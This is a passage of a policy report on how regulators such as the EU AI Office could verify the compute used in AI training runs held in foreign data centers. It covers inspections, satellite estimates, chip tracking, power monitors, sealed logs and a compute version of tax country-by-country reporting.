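Inspecting offshore runs would take few staff. If 30 people had spent the full nine weeks in Hong Kong working only on the eight audits, they would have used 270 staff-weeks, or about 34 per audit. At that rate, eight full-time inspectors could examine about ten offshore runs a year, not counting travel and report writing. Hiring people who understand large clusters would be harder, since AI companies want them too.

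### Who could inspect locally

Host governments may prefer their own inspectors, and foreign verifiers sometimes get more information through host authorities than by inspecting directly. Hong Kong's audit regulator obtained its first mainland audit working papers from China's finance ministry in December 2020, when American regulators still lacked access, according to RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection of Chinese audit*. It used such papers to complete two investigations in 2021.

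Malaysia is probably the best candidate for this. Its Energy Commission regulates electricity supply on the peninsula and could presumably get meter readings, and the law the government is considering could give another agency access to operators' logs. Malaysian drug inspectors have also belonged to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme since 2002. This international body trains inspectors and checks that its members work to a common standard, so Malaysia has experience running inspections that foreign regulators take seriously.

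Independence would be a bigger problem in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's technology regulator already oversees data centers, but it would have to inspect Humain, which the crown prince chairs. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser chairs both the AI council and G42. A foreign verifier could reasonably ask to bring its own expert on visits by the regulator or the council.

A private auditor is the other option. Large accounting firms have offices in all these countries, and certification companies already visit data centers to check their security. The auditor could count the chips, read the logs and keep working papers, which the AI Office would inspect, much as the PCAOB does. This arrangement needs fewer foreign officials on site. But the Gridsum case is a good reason not to let the developer choose its auditor. Somebody also has to inspect the auditors regularly.

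### The international network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is an existing body that might seem suited to carrying out inspections. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

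The network's members compare methods for evaluating finished AI models and run joint tests, for example of how models behave in different languages or as agents. The network has no legal powers or inspectors, and it doesn't check how much compute a developer used. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE weren't among the founders. Singapore was a founder, but its institute has no authority in neighboring Johor.

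The network could still do for compute what the pharmaceutical scheme does for drug inspections. Its members could agree on how to calculate total training compute from scheduler logs, try the method on clusters in their own countries, and train inspectors from host states. This would need no treaty and would make later mutual recognition more realistic. Some members might not want it, however, because it would take the network away from its current work on models.

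### Inspecting a run that is already over

A factory usually makes the same drug for years, so an inspector who comes late can still watch production. Once a training run ends, another customer uses the chips and only records of the run remain. This is a strong objection to relying on inspections months after the run, but it doesn't rule out inspection altogether.

Audit inspectors always review finished work. Their inspections succeed because American rules require auditors to document their evidence and keep it for seven years. Drug makers must also keep records and samples of each batch after selling the rest. No equivalent rule requires data center operators to keep scheduler logs, so the first step would be to create one, in law or in the rental contract.

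Records can still be false, as financial auditors learned in 1938. McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported about $19 million in inventory and money owed by customers that didn't exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without counting the inventory or writing to the customers. Auditors soon made both steps standard. The equivalent steps for verifying compute are counting chips during the training run and asking the power company and chip seller for their own records of what they supplied.

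Visits during the run would have to be frequent and unannounced. One visit on a random day of the year has about a 25% chance of falling within a given 90-day run, and four have a 68% chance:

1 − (1 − 90/365)⁴ ≈ 0.68

The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer learns that it will. If the notice arrives before the training run or early in it, the inspector can choose a day to visit during the run. The dishonest developer in the example wouldn't give notice, so inspectors would still need to visit large sites at random.

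Even after a well-timed visit, the length of the run and the average utilisation have to come from records kept throughout the run. The operator could give a local auditor a copy of the logs every week, before anyone knew which weeks an inspector would ask about. An inspector who visited on day 40 could then check that day's entry against what was in the building. A developer that wanted to lie would have to falsify its logs from the first week and risk an inspection exposing the false entries.

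## Measuring a foreign data center from outside or through its hardware

A verifier that can't get an inspector into a foreign data center can still estimate the site's size from satellite images, permits and company accounts. It can use that estimate to calculate the most computing the site could have done in a given period. To find out how much of the site's computing was used to train one model, the verifier needs devices in the building or in the chips, which requires the consent of the operator and usually of the host state. Many of those devices are still designs or prototypes.

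### Satellite images

*Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the best public method for estimating the capacity of individual data centers. Epoch AI's staff look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The cooling units are the most useful for measurement, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans, then estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two more steps lead to a chip count:

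IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of other computing equipment

"IT power" covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives the site's maximum FLOP per second.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice it has been more accurate, at 77–118% of the reference value where the group had one, although the group tuned the model partly on that data. The group expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It occasionally makes larger mistakes. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it confused two types of cooling equipment.

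Images can also show whether a building is running. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on signs of fan movement, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars. Infrared images show heat directly, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started up. Unlike satellites, drones usually need permission to fly over a site. Heat shows that chips are drawing power, but not what they are computing. No one seems to have published the error of compute estimates made from infrared images alone.

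Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, and many sites below 100 MW are missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so a regulator that wanted to fill the gaps would need its own image analysts.

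### Grid connections, permits and accounts

A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its power lines are easy to see from space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would treat unusually high power use as a reason to inspect. It adds that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence.

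This works less well for smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW and cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that level. The running example's 22 MW training run would therefore not stand out by its load. Meter readings also require the power company's cooperation, so without consent a verifier can use only the visible equipment and whatever the grid operator publishes.

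Where governments publish permits, these are more precise. American air quality permits list a data center's diesel generators and their capacity, which often matches the site's peak power demand. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave 139–190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, and they describe plans that may change.

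To convert power into FLOP, the verifier also needs to know which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers this from sales records, assuming that a company's chips start running about a quarter after it buys them. This inference is difficult if nobody knows who owns the chips, or if the sales record lists only a billing address in Singapore.

Company accounts are a cruder check. The group's cost model assumes $26 billion of servers and network equipment per gigawatt of IT power, so $500 million would buy equipment for about 19 MW, or roughly 16,000 H100s. The model has no published error estimate, and prices vary with discounts and chip type. Accounts also tend to combine spending on many sites, so they are more useful for setting an upper limit on what a company could own in total than for estimating what it has in Riyadh.

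### The most that 22 MW could do

Suppose a satellite estimate puts the site in the example at 22 MW, including cooling. At 1.4 kW per chip, it has room for about 16,000 H100s. If they all trained for 90 days at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, they would perform:

16,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.60 ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the ceiling between 5.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer declared 9.8 × 10²⁴, which is well below the lower figure, so the estimate doesn't contradict the declaration.

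The ceiling is more useful for ruling runs out. A site of this size probably couldn't have completed the 40,000-chip run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days using 16-bit numbers, so a verifier looking for that run could concentrate on larger sites. The verifier could also ask the developer why its paperwork lists only 3,200 chips at a site with room for an estimated 16,000.

### A published estimate for Johor

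Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a much larger site in Johor, Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 584,000 H100s. The estimate, updated in October 2026, combines satellite and drone images with the operator's statements and data on which chips were available. The owner of the chips is unknown.

About half of this capacity is in four buildings that still looked unfinished in April. The October figure assumes they needed three more months of construction and three months to reach full capacity. The latest high-resolution satellite image on the page is from March.

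The site's estimated peak is 1.16 × 10²¹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, which may be generous for that format, 90 days would give:

1.16 × 10²¹ × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 360 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the power estimate were 1.4 times too high, the site would have 135 MW less than published, and that difference is enough to power six runs like the one in the example. Nobody could detect a single run of that size by estimating the whole site's capacity.

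A mistake about the chips can matter more than one about the power. The estimate implies about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the two oldest buildings and 1,300 in the four newest. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, the figure is about 480.

Estimates for other offshore sites vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* gives 72 MW for a site in Indonesia and names Oracle as the owner. The data center operator states the same figure in a video. By contrast, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 200 MW for December 2026 from a high-resolution image taken more than a year earlier, when the buildings were half finished. A verifier could order a newer image from a commercial satellite company.

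### Chip location checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a run can use several sites. Inspectors could start right away by counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. A remote check would avoid repeated visits:

1. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip.
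2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance.
4. Servers in other places repeat the test and narrow down the location.

A chip that replies to a server within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out Shenzhen. It wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or just across the border in Johor.

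The method requires new chips or a second processor next to each existing one, and the key needs better protection than current chips offer. An export licence could make such checks a condition of sale. The checks would help establish how many chips were in a country and when, but not which developer used them or for what.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts about how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. Three of the tasks they identify matter for verifying training compute. The verifier has to confirm that the declared training took place, that the declared data centers did no other large training, and that there are no undeclared data centers.

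They propose six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle do all of this:

| Layer | What the verifier gets | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Limited versions exist, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Suitable devices and analysis still needed |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Chip-hours, and a test of the declared training | Basic meters exist, analysis unfinished |
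| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Common in other fields |
| Staff interviews | Answers to compare with the declaration | Common in other fields |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without cooperation | Exists, with uncertain results |

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. Intelligence gathering is the only full layer that needs no consent, but a regulator such as the AI Office has no intelligence service and would depend on governments to share their findings.

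The first layer could eventually give the smallest errors. Some chips already support Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run agreed software on data that neither has to reveal to the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to pilot confidential safety tests. But if existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that rely on staff could start soonest. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, which it trained on a cluster like the one in the example, so a false declaration may be noticed by many people. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that no one stands out for visiting. They warn that these layers could weaken as AI takes over more of the staff's work.

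### Power and network monitors

With meters inside the data center, a verifier can do what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest version has four steps:

1. A meter on each server records when its chips are active, which gives the total chip-hours.
2. The verifier confirms the declared training and calculates how many operations it required.
3. It converts those operations into chip-hours, assuming an efficient run.
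4. It compares the two totals and asks the developer to explain the difference.

In the example, the meters would show 34.6 million chip-hours, but the declared training would need only 6.9 million at 40% utilisation. The developer couldn't explain the difference by claiming 8% utilisation, because the verifier uses the rate an efficient run would achieve instead of the developer's figure.

An honest developer could also have trouble accounting for its chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 50% utilisation and the developer achieved 40%, a fifth of those hours would appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling each type of training more carefully, or helping developers reach the expected efficiency. They accept that this layer will have significant error bars.

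In the example, one meter per eight-chip server would require 2,000 meters. Counting active chip-hours with them is fairly easy, but working out the number of operations from power readings is harder because the power used per operation varies with the chip, its temperature and the type of work.

Rapid power readings may reveal what type of work the chips are doing. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, this cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by around 30% during the exchange. For the 22 MW run, that would be a swing of several megawatts. Monthly electricity bills wouldn't show this swing, and the method still has to be tested on a real facility's meter.

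Network taps would provide more detail. Each tap would copy a random sample of the data moving between servers, and a secured computer would check whether the sample is consistent with the declared training. Sampling is necessary because a connection carrying 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would capture more data, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the system.

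*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* makes a related proposal to add tamper-resistant verification devices to AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Funding has been small for hardware this difficult to develop. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for the idea in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for a wider range of chip mechanisms in 2025.

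Limiting the network might be easier than monitoring it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still serve users, since sending text takes little bandwidth, but it couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. If the 12,800 disputed chips in the example had been in 100 such groups, the developer's claim that they were serving users would be much more believable. The operator would have to install the limits before the run and let inspectors check them, but nobody would need to see the developer's code.

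### Sealed logs and re-running

A sealed log lets a developer keep its records private while making later changes detectable. The method uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file:

1. During training, the developer or a network device computes a fingerprint of each part of the log and sends it to the verifier.
2. The developer stores the log itself.
3. After the run, the verifier picks parts at random.
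4. The developer enters those parts into a secure computer, which confirms that they match the fingerprints and compares them with the declared run.
5. The verifier receives only the result in an agreed format.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system of this kind in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a more elaborate design, which sends all of a cluster's traffic through a verifier-controlled device and records sealed copies of it. The developer must then show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would predict randomly chosen outputs.

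Sealed logs suit offshore runs because the original records can stay in the host country. The verifier abroad holds only a fingerprint of each log, which doesn't reveal the log's contents. For logs kept in China, Article 36 of the Data Security Law is broad enough that sending even the fingerprint might need approval. The seal proves only that a record hasn't changed since the developer sealed it, so the verifier still needs a meter or tap to show that the record was complete and accurate at that point.

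Partial re-running tests whether the declared training really happened. The developer saves checkpoints and the data and code used between them. The verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on a secure cluster, and checks whether the result nearly matches the later checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly. In some experiments, these normal differences were much smaller than the ones false records produced.

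The verifier can do this without repeating the whole run. If 5% of the segments were false, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 segments in the 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, 60 checks would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 86 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $30 million. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would cut the work to about nine days, but take ten times the storage.

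Baker and colleagues say that re-running needs additional tests to rule out false records, and that researchers have tried these tests only on a limited scale. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult because the model generates some of its training data during training.

### How soon it could work

Published estimates of when verification will be possible differ widely. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says verifiers can check the amount, location and allocation of compute now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, says checks on data centers are possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort to build special hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most of the methods it covers need years of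 research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. Baker and colleagues give no date and say confidence in the technical layers depends on solving a long list of problems.

Some newer proposals are meant to be put in place quickly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centers, but the design isn't yet ready for laboratory testing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates bandwidth limits as feasible with a year's preparation and predicts prototypes of some other measures within months.

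Opinions also differ on how good the first version has to be. Baker and colleagues consider classifying work as training or serving users from general measurements too coarse, and treat it as a supplement. A reader commenting on the working paper would base an early-warning system mainly on this classification, because a warning doesn't have to prove what a cluster was doing. The reader's argument is quite persuasive for a verifier that can follow up with questions and an inspection.

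Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about who might be lying. The slower estimates mostly assume a government that could get its chip makers, cloud companies and developers to help with a deception. A European verifier checking a private developer in Johor has an easier problem, because it could probably trust the activity counters in Nvidia's chips. Baker and colleagues note that external sensors for estimating compute are unnecessary in that case. Counters, sealed logs and a few ordinary meters could then be enough, and using them would mainly require the operator's agreement. The verifier would have more reason to want independent hardware when checking Humain or G42, which are close to their governments.

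### Runs spread over several countries

Developers can increasingly train one model across several data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifiers may therefore have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Satellite surveys are least effective for sites that small.

Suppose the 16,000 chips in the example are split evenly among five countries. Each site has 3,200 chips, draws about 4.5 MW and performs 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, although training the whole model took 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five local inspectors could each report an accurate figure without knowing that the model had passed the threshold. To detect this, they would need a common label for the run and someone to add up their results.

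Splitting training across five sites hinders some verification methods more than others. Re-running works wherever the training took place, if the developer kept the checkpoints and data. Staff may also know about the whole run, and chip tracking can follow the hardware to each site. But compute accounting needs meters at all five sites, so it requires consent from five operators and probably five governments.

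If one country refuses, the verifier can combine measurements at the four open sites with a satellite estimate of the closed one. The measurements would establish 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The satellite estimate might put the closed site at 4.5 MW. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4, the verifier would assume that the site holds up to 4,500 H100s. At 60% utilisation, these could add at most 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The total would be between 3.9 × 10²⁵ and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is imprecise but entirely above the EU threshold.

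## Country-by-country tax reporting as a template for compute disclosure

Local inspectors would each see only part of a training run split between several countries. Tax authorities used to have much the same problem with multinational companies, because each authority saw little beyond the profits in its own country. Two systems now give them a wider view. Country-by-country reporting makes a large company list its activities in every country in one table, and the Common Reporting Standard makes banks report the accounts of foreign customers. Governments exchange both kinds of information automatically. A compute disclosure system would need parts of both.

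### One table for the whole company

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, designed country-by-country reporting with the G20 to combat profit shifting, in which companies move profits on paper to places with low taxes. A multinational group must report if its worldwide revenue was at least €750 million the previous year. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015) estimated that this threshold would exempt 85–90% of multinational groups but still cover about 90% of corporate revenue.

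The main table has one row per country. Each row gives the group's revenue, profit, tax paid, tax due for the year, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets there. A second table lists every company in the group and what it does. If a subsidiary has €200 million in profit and three employees, a tax officer can see at once that it needs a closer look.

The model law and agreement in the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015) set out the process:

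1. The ultimate parent collects the figures from its subsidiaries.
2. It files the report with its home tax authority within 12 months of the end of the financial year.
3. The home authority sends the report to the other participating countries where the group operates, normally within 15 months of the end of the year.
4. Those countries use it to decide which companies to examine.

Each subsidiary also has to tell its own tax authority which company will file the report and where, so the authority knows when a report is missing.

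### When the home state doesn't pass the report on

A subsidiary may have to file the whole group's report with its own tax authority. This "local filing" applies if the parent's country doesn't require a report, has a tax treaty with the subsidiary's country but no agreement to exchange these reports, or persistently fails to send them.

Hugger (2019) explains in *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* that tax authorities don't exchange locally filed reports, so a group could have to file in several countries. To avoid this, the group can appoint one subsidiary as a "surrogate parent". The surrogate files once, in a country that does exchange reports, and the other countries accept that filing.

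The United States requires the reports but hasn't joined the multilateral agreement for exchanging them. It sends them only to countries with which it has a bilateral agreement, according to Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler (2024), in *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?*

### Limits on use and yearly reviews

Governments that receive the reports must keep them confidential and use them mainly to assess risk. A tax authority can't raise a company's tax bill based on the report alone, and if it tries, its government must concede the increase in talks with the other country. But the tax authority can use the report to open an audit and charge more tax if the audit justifies it.

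A country that suspects an error can notify the company's home authority, which then has to act under its own law. If a partner misuses the reports or doesn't send them, a country can suspend the exchange after consulting that partner.

Governments also review each other's compliance every year. The latest review, the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), covers 142 jurisdictions. A year earlier, more than 120 had filing laws, and pairs of jurisdictions had over 4,900 exchange relationships, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). Fewer had met the conditions for receiving reports. Dancau's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025) states that 89 had sufficient measures for appropriate use.

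### Banks that report on their customers

Companies file country-by-country reports about themselves, but under the Common Reporting Standard, which governments agreed in 2014, banks and other financial institutions report on their customers. They identify accounts that belong to residents of other countries and report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own tax authority, which sends the information once a year to the countries where the customers live. Previously, a tax authority had to ask about a taxpayer and give grounds for suspicion (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*). By 2022 the standard covered about €12.6 trillion, and 125 tax administrations took part in 2025.

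The United States, the world's largest financial center, doesn't take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which makes foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States to a withholding tax. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) point out in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* that FATCA is mainly about receiving information, while the common standard is mainly about providing it.

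### Did companies pay more tax?

Hugger compared companies above and below the €750 million reporting threshold, using financial data on over 11,000 companies. The effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) rose by about one percentage point among companies that had to report, relative to those that didn't. But the total tax they paid didn't rise, perhaps because they reduced their economic activity or used past losses to lower their bills.

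Other estimates vary. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, 2020) found an increase of one to two points and limited effects on profit shifting. *Country-by-country reporting and corporate tax avoidance* (Yang, 2022) found about 1.7 points among listed Chinese companies. Tuinsma, de Witte and colleagues (2023) estimated six points, but they studied only EU-based groups with revenue close to the threshold, so their result may not apply to the largest companies.

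*The Effect of U.S. Country-by-Country Reporting* (Nessa et al., 2022) used confidential tax records from 2011 to 2018 and found no evidence that the reporting changed profit shifting by American companies. It also found that American tax returns already contained much of the information in the reports. Compute reports might have a larger effect, because regulators know very little about offshore training runs.

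Doeleman and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. If large profits in a tax haven attract auditors, a company has a reason to limit the profit it shifts there and to shift it from the countries where doing so saves the most tax. Their data on 50,128 subsidiaries fit this explanation. After reporting began, subsidiaries became more profitable in lower-tax countries and less profitable in higher-tax ones.

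### Did companies move?

Some companies seem to have moved real activity to match the profits they reported. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) studied multinationals in Europe from 2012 to 2018. In six countries with favourable tax rules, including Ireland and Luxembourg, tangible assets as a share of total assets rose by about two percentage points more in subsidiaries of groups that had to report than in those of smaller groups, and spending on staff rose by about 5% more. The reporting groups also closed subsidiaries in tax havens. The study of American tax records found no such movement of activity.

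Other companies may have avoided reporting altogether. Hugger found that by 2018, over 20% more companies were just below the €750 million revenue threshold than he would have expected without the rule. A compute threshold would probably have a similar effect, and a developer can adjust the size of a training run more easily than a company can adjust its revenue.

### What happened to offshore deposits

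Casi and colleagues used quarterly figures on cross-border bank deposits from late 2014 to late 2017. After tax havens passed laws to adopt the Common Reporting Standard, deposits there fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion, relative to those in other countries. When the standard took effect, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to those in other countries that aren't havens.

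The timing suggests that some people moved their money to avoid the reports. The data can't prove this because they show totals for each pair of countries, not individual transfers. The American increase was larger than the fall in the havens studied, so at least some of the increase must have come from elsewhere.

Automatic exchange can work even when the money stays offshore. Parrinello describes a study of Danish tax data which estimated that the standard had closed about 70% of the country's offshore tax gap. Total offshore wealth didn't fall, but tax authorities could see more of it.

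Denmark may be an unusually good case. Worldwide, the wealth that tax havens report is about 40% below estimates of what they hold. Using records of bank transfers to Norway, Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Information* that enforcement explains part of the difference. Parrinello reports that people brought home up to 73% more money from havens that enforced the standard strictly, and no more from havens where enforcement was weak.

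Some investors bought assets that the standard doesn't cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate.

### A compute table

The compute version below is this report's own adaptation of the tax rules. Each developer files one table with its home state, and each data center operator separately reports its large customers to the host state. The governments then exchange both reports.

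A developer would have to file if it used more than 4 million H100-hours in a year, adding up all countries and converting other chips to H100s. With 16-bit numbers and 60% utilisation, that is enough for:

4 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.60 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A developer would therefore normally have to file before it could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Unlike the EU and American duties, this one wouldn't depend on the developer's own estimate of training compute, so the developer in the running example would have to file even if it declared only 3,200 of its chips.

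Suppose this developer has its headquarters in Canada and sells its model in the EU. It runs 2,000 chips of its own in Canada and rents 1,000 in Ireland, all year round, for experiments and serving users. It also rents 16,000 chips in Johor for 90 days, trains a model with 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and declares 3,200 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, its table would be:

| Country | Operator | Chips (H100s) | Chip-hours | Energy | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP |
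|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The developer | 2,000 | 17.5 million | 24.5 GWh | 0 |
| Ireland | A cloud company | 1,000 | 8.8 million | 12.3 GWh | 0 |
| Malaysia | A local operator | 3,200 | 6.9 million | 9.7 GWh | 0 |

The chip-hours cover everything the chips did, including experiments, failed runs and serving users. If the table allowed the same exclusions as the European Commission's guidelines, the developer could omit the other 12,800 chips and later say they were running experiments.

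### How the operator's report exposes the gap

The operator in Johor files its own report with the Malaysian government, based on its billing records. Malaysia sends the entry for this developer to Canada, where the developer has its headquarters, and to the EU, where it sells the model. Canada sends the developer's table to the EU. The AI Office can then compare the two:

| Malaysia | Developer's report | Operator's report | Difference |
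|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,200 | 16,000 | 12,800 |
| Chip-hours | 6.91 million | 34.56 million | 27.65 million |
| Energy | 9.7 GWh | 48.4 GWh | 38.7 GWh |

Small differences would be normal, because chips break down and operators bill for idle time, but a fivefold difference needs an explanation. Under use limits like those in tax, the AI Office couldn't fine the developer based on this comparison alone, since the operator might have listed another customer's chips by mistake. But it could formally request the developer's logs and invoices and ask about the discrepancy, which it would have had no reason to suspect without the exchange.

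The exchange would also help with a training run split between five countries. If each operator reported 3,200 chips and 6.9 million chip-hours for the same customer over the same 90 days, the AI Office could add up the reports to get a total of 34.6 million chip-hours. The AI Office would still need the developer's records to show that all five sites had trained one model.

The tax deadlines would be far too late. If the run took place from January to March 2027, the developer could file as late as December 2028 and the EU might receive the report in March 2029, two years after the operator reassigned the chips. Quarterly reports, exchanged within a month, would give the AI Office a reasonable chance of asking for the logs before the operator deletes them.

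### False reports that match

Exchanging two reports doesn't prove that either is true. The developer could persuade the operator to report 3,200 chips as well, or it could own the operator.

Banking provides a warning about this. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) studied how well reporting works when the tax authority that receives the information can't check the bank that supplied it. They used leaked data on more than 37,000 accounts at a bank in the Isle of Man. According to Parrinello's summary, the bank itself didn't have to report 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries. The rules let it pass the duty to investment funds, trust companies and other firms, some of which the customers controlled, so those customers were in effect reporting on themselves.

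To prevent this, a compute rule should require the company that runs the data center to report, even if a reseller or a shell company signs the rental contract. Some of these companies provide only space and electricity, so the owner of the chips would have to report too. When a developer runs its own data center, as the one in the example does in Canada, the only independent figures would come from the power company and the chip seller.

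The names on the two reports also have to match. Parrinello reports that tax authorities could match 82–96% of accounts held directly by individuals, but in Denmark and Britain only 60% of the passive companies that should have been reported could be linked to their true owners. A developer that rents chips through a shell company could exploit the same weakness. American shell companies may be especially hard to trace, because American companies no longer have to report their real owners to the U.S. Treasury (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*).

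A developer could report every chip-hour correctly and still claim that no run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the two reports would agree. But at 40% utilisation, 34.56 million chip-hours are enough for 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the zero in the last column would give the AI Office a reason to ask questions, much as large profits alongside three employees give a tax authority one. The AI Office would need usage records, and sometimes a site inspection, to determine whether any run had passed the threshold.

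### If a country doesn't take part

Local filing could replace exchange between governments when a developer's home state doesn't take part. If the United States didn't exchange an American developer's table, the EU could require the developer to file in Brussels, through its authorised representative if it had no European subsidiary.

A host state that doesn't take part is a bigger problem. If Malaysia stayed out, the developer could still send its table to the EU, but nobody would send the operator's report, so the EU would have nothing to check the false row against. A multinational cloud company might be able to report from its home country instead, but the scheme would not cover a local operator with no business elsewhere.

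Developers might also choose host states for this reason, as some depositors seem to have chosen the United States. The EU could discourage this by treating runs in non-participating countries as higher risk and asking for more evidence, but that would also burden developers who went there for cheap electricity.

The United States could fill many of the gaps by copying FATCA. It could make regular usage reports a condition of supplying advanced chips, so an operator in Riyadh that refused would have trouble buying more. This might reach more operators than a voluntary agreement between governments, but Washington would receive the reports and decide whether to share them. Its record in tax suggests it would prefer bilateral deals. Without American participation, European authorities would receive no operator reports from the country with more than half the world's computing capacity.

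Governments would also need a new legal basis. The tax exchanges rely on the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters and other tax treaties, which limit how governments may use the information. Tax authorities therefore can't simply add chip-hours to their existing reports and pass them to the AI Office. A smaller agreement between the EU, Canada, Malaysia and a few other host states would be a more realistic start than a system with 125 members.

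### Sharper worries about secrecy

Tax reports contain sensitive business information, but compute reports could reveal more. A competitor could use them to estimate how large a developer's next model will be and when it will be ready. A hostile government could learn which data centers are worth attacking or infiltrating. A host government with close ties to a local AI company might share the figures with that company.

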